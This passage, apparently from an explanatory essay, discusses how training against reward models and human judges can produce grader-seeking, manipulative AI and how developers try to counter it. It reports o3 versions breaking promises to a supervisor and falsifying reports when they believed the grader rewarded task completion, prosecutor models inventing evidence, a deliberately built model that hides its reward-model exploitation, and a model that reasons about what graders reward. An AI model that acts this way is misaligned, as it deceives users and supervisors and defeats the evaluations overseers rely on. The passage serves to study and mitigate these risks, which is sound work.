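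Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran such a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. They trained each version on thousands of invented documents to give it new beliefs. In one set of documents, the grader (the automated process that scores answers during training) rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these two goals. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task.

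| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports, and in harmless choices of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

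These results show that training can produce a model that adapts to its grader, but the grader was automated and the tasks involved code, so they don't show that such a model would exploit people's moral biases. Højmark and colleagues also caution that a model may consider its grader in some settings but not others.

Dishonest behavior alone does not prove manipulation. When Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models were asked whether their own invented claims were true, they often failed to recognize them as false, and they got worse at this as training continued. Some of the false claims were therefore probably mistakes that training had rewarded.

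Researchers can also build a manipulative model on purpose. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released one that exploits biases in reward models and conceals this. The model is useful for testing detection methods but is not evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

### Reasons for less alarm

Many judgments of plain wrongdoing are too strong for a cue to reverse. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the most flattering of 100 descriptions adds about 1.25 points to approval. If a fraudulent plan has 3 points less merit than an honest one, even its best description will not raise its approval above the honest plan's. Cues matter most when the options are close in merit, and choosing the slightly worse one then does less harm.

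This argument assumes that people know what the system did. A system that can't make fraud sound acceptable might still hide it, or invent evidence as the prosecutors did. Robust verdicts protect people much better from flattering descriptions than from false ones.

Optimization also improves merit when the reward model can detect it. It reduced sycophancy on most of the prompts Shapira and colleagues tested, and it raised accuracy after Chandna and colleagues fixed the setup. Developers also usually penalize a system for moving too far from its starting behavior, which limits how much it can exploit errors in the reward model.

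Developers can also balance out a bias they know about, for example by showing cases in both frames, or give less weight to suspect ratings. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate the probability D that bias had influenced each choice in the training data. They then set a reliability value for the choice:

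reliability = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the probability at which reliability falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that is 10% likely to be biased has a reliability of 0.98, and one that is 90% likely to be biased has a reliability of 0.02. Reward models trained this way produced systems that preferred biased answers less often, even when most of the training choices were biased.

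But Horter and colleagues simulated the biased choices and tested errors such as the gambler's fallacy, where the correct answer is known. With moral verdicts, such as Anna's conflicting answers about Switch, choices alone don't show which answer is biased.

### Safeguards during training

Using varied judges reduces the effects of cues that influence some people and not others. Suppose half the variance of the cue in the first example comes from reactions that all judges share, and half from reactions specific to each judge. Averaging ten judges would cut the cue's contribution to the best of 100 answers from 0.56 to 0.32. Adding more judges could not bring it below 0.30, because averaging does not remove the shared half.

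Judges may also have more in common than their backgrounds suggest. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could shift raters' judgments, since many are contractors whose training, pay and tasks the same company controls. A diverse group of tired raters may all favor answers that are quick to read. Stricter judges are not a simple solution either. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors used false information in 73% of cases after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all cases after training against a stubborn one.

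Fresh evaluation means testing the finished system with judges whose ratings weren't used in training. In the first example, new judges who respond to the same cue will also give the winning answer 2.8 points of approval, so the test will miss the problem. Judges who don't respond to the cue will give it 2.2, and the 0.6-point difference will expose the problem. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update failed in the first way because it relied on new users for much the same kind of approval that had helped cause the sycophancy. New judges would be more useful if they had more time, better information or a neutral description of the system's acts.

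A system that recognizes it is being evaluated can defeat the evaluation. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that said it should side with users because graders would reward that. Developers can collect new ratings of the system's latest answers and train it again, but Hahm and colleagues found that this did not fully remove planted unwanted traits without making the answers worse.

Developers can also penalize the system for relying on a cue. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common. If every agreeing answer scored one point higher than every correcting answer, that penalty would be one point. The penalty would not remove any sycophancy the system had before this stage of training.

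A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs requires a detector that recognizes agreement, and a system trained against the detector may find wording it misses. Shapira and colleagues point out that selective framing is especially hard to classify. The penalty also requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is often impossible for moral questions. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining penalties with guidance on honest persuasion and a few clean examples, but still had to trade persuasiveness against honesty. Making the models better at detecting false claims did not reliably make them more honest.

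For moral verdicts, developers could instead use the consistency test in training, penalizing a system whenever its answers to two descriptions of the same act differ. The system could still avoid the penalty by giving the same wrong answer twice, or it could become less sensitive to the cue the penalty targets but more sensitive to others. Developers should therefore keep some cues out of training and use them only for testing.
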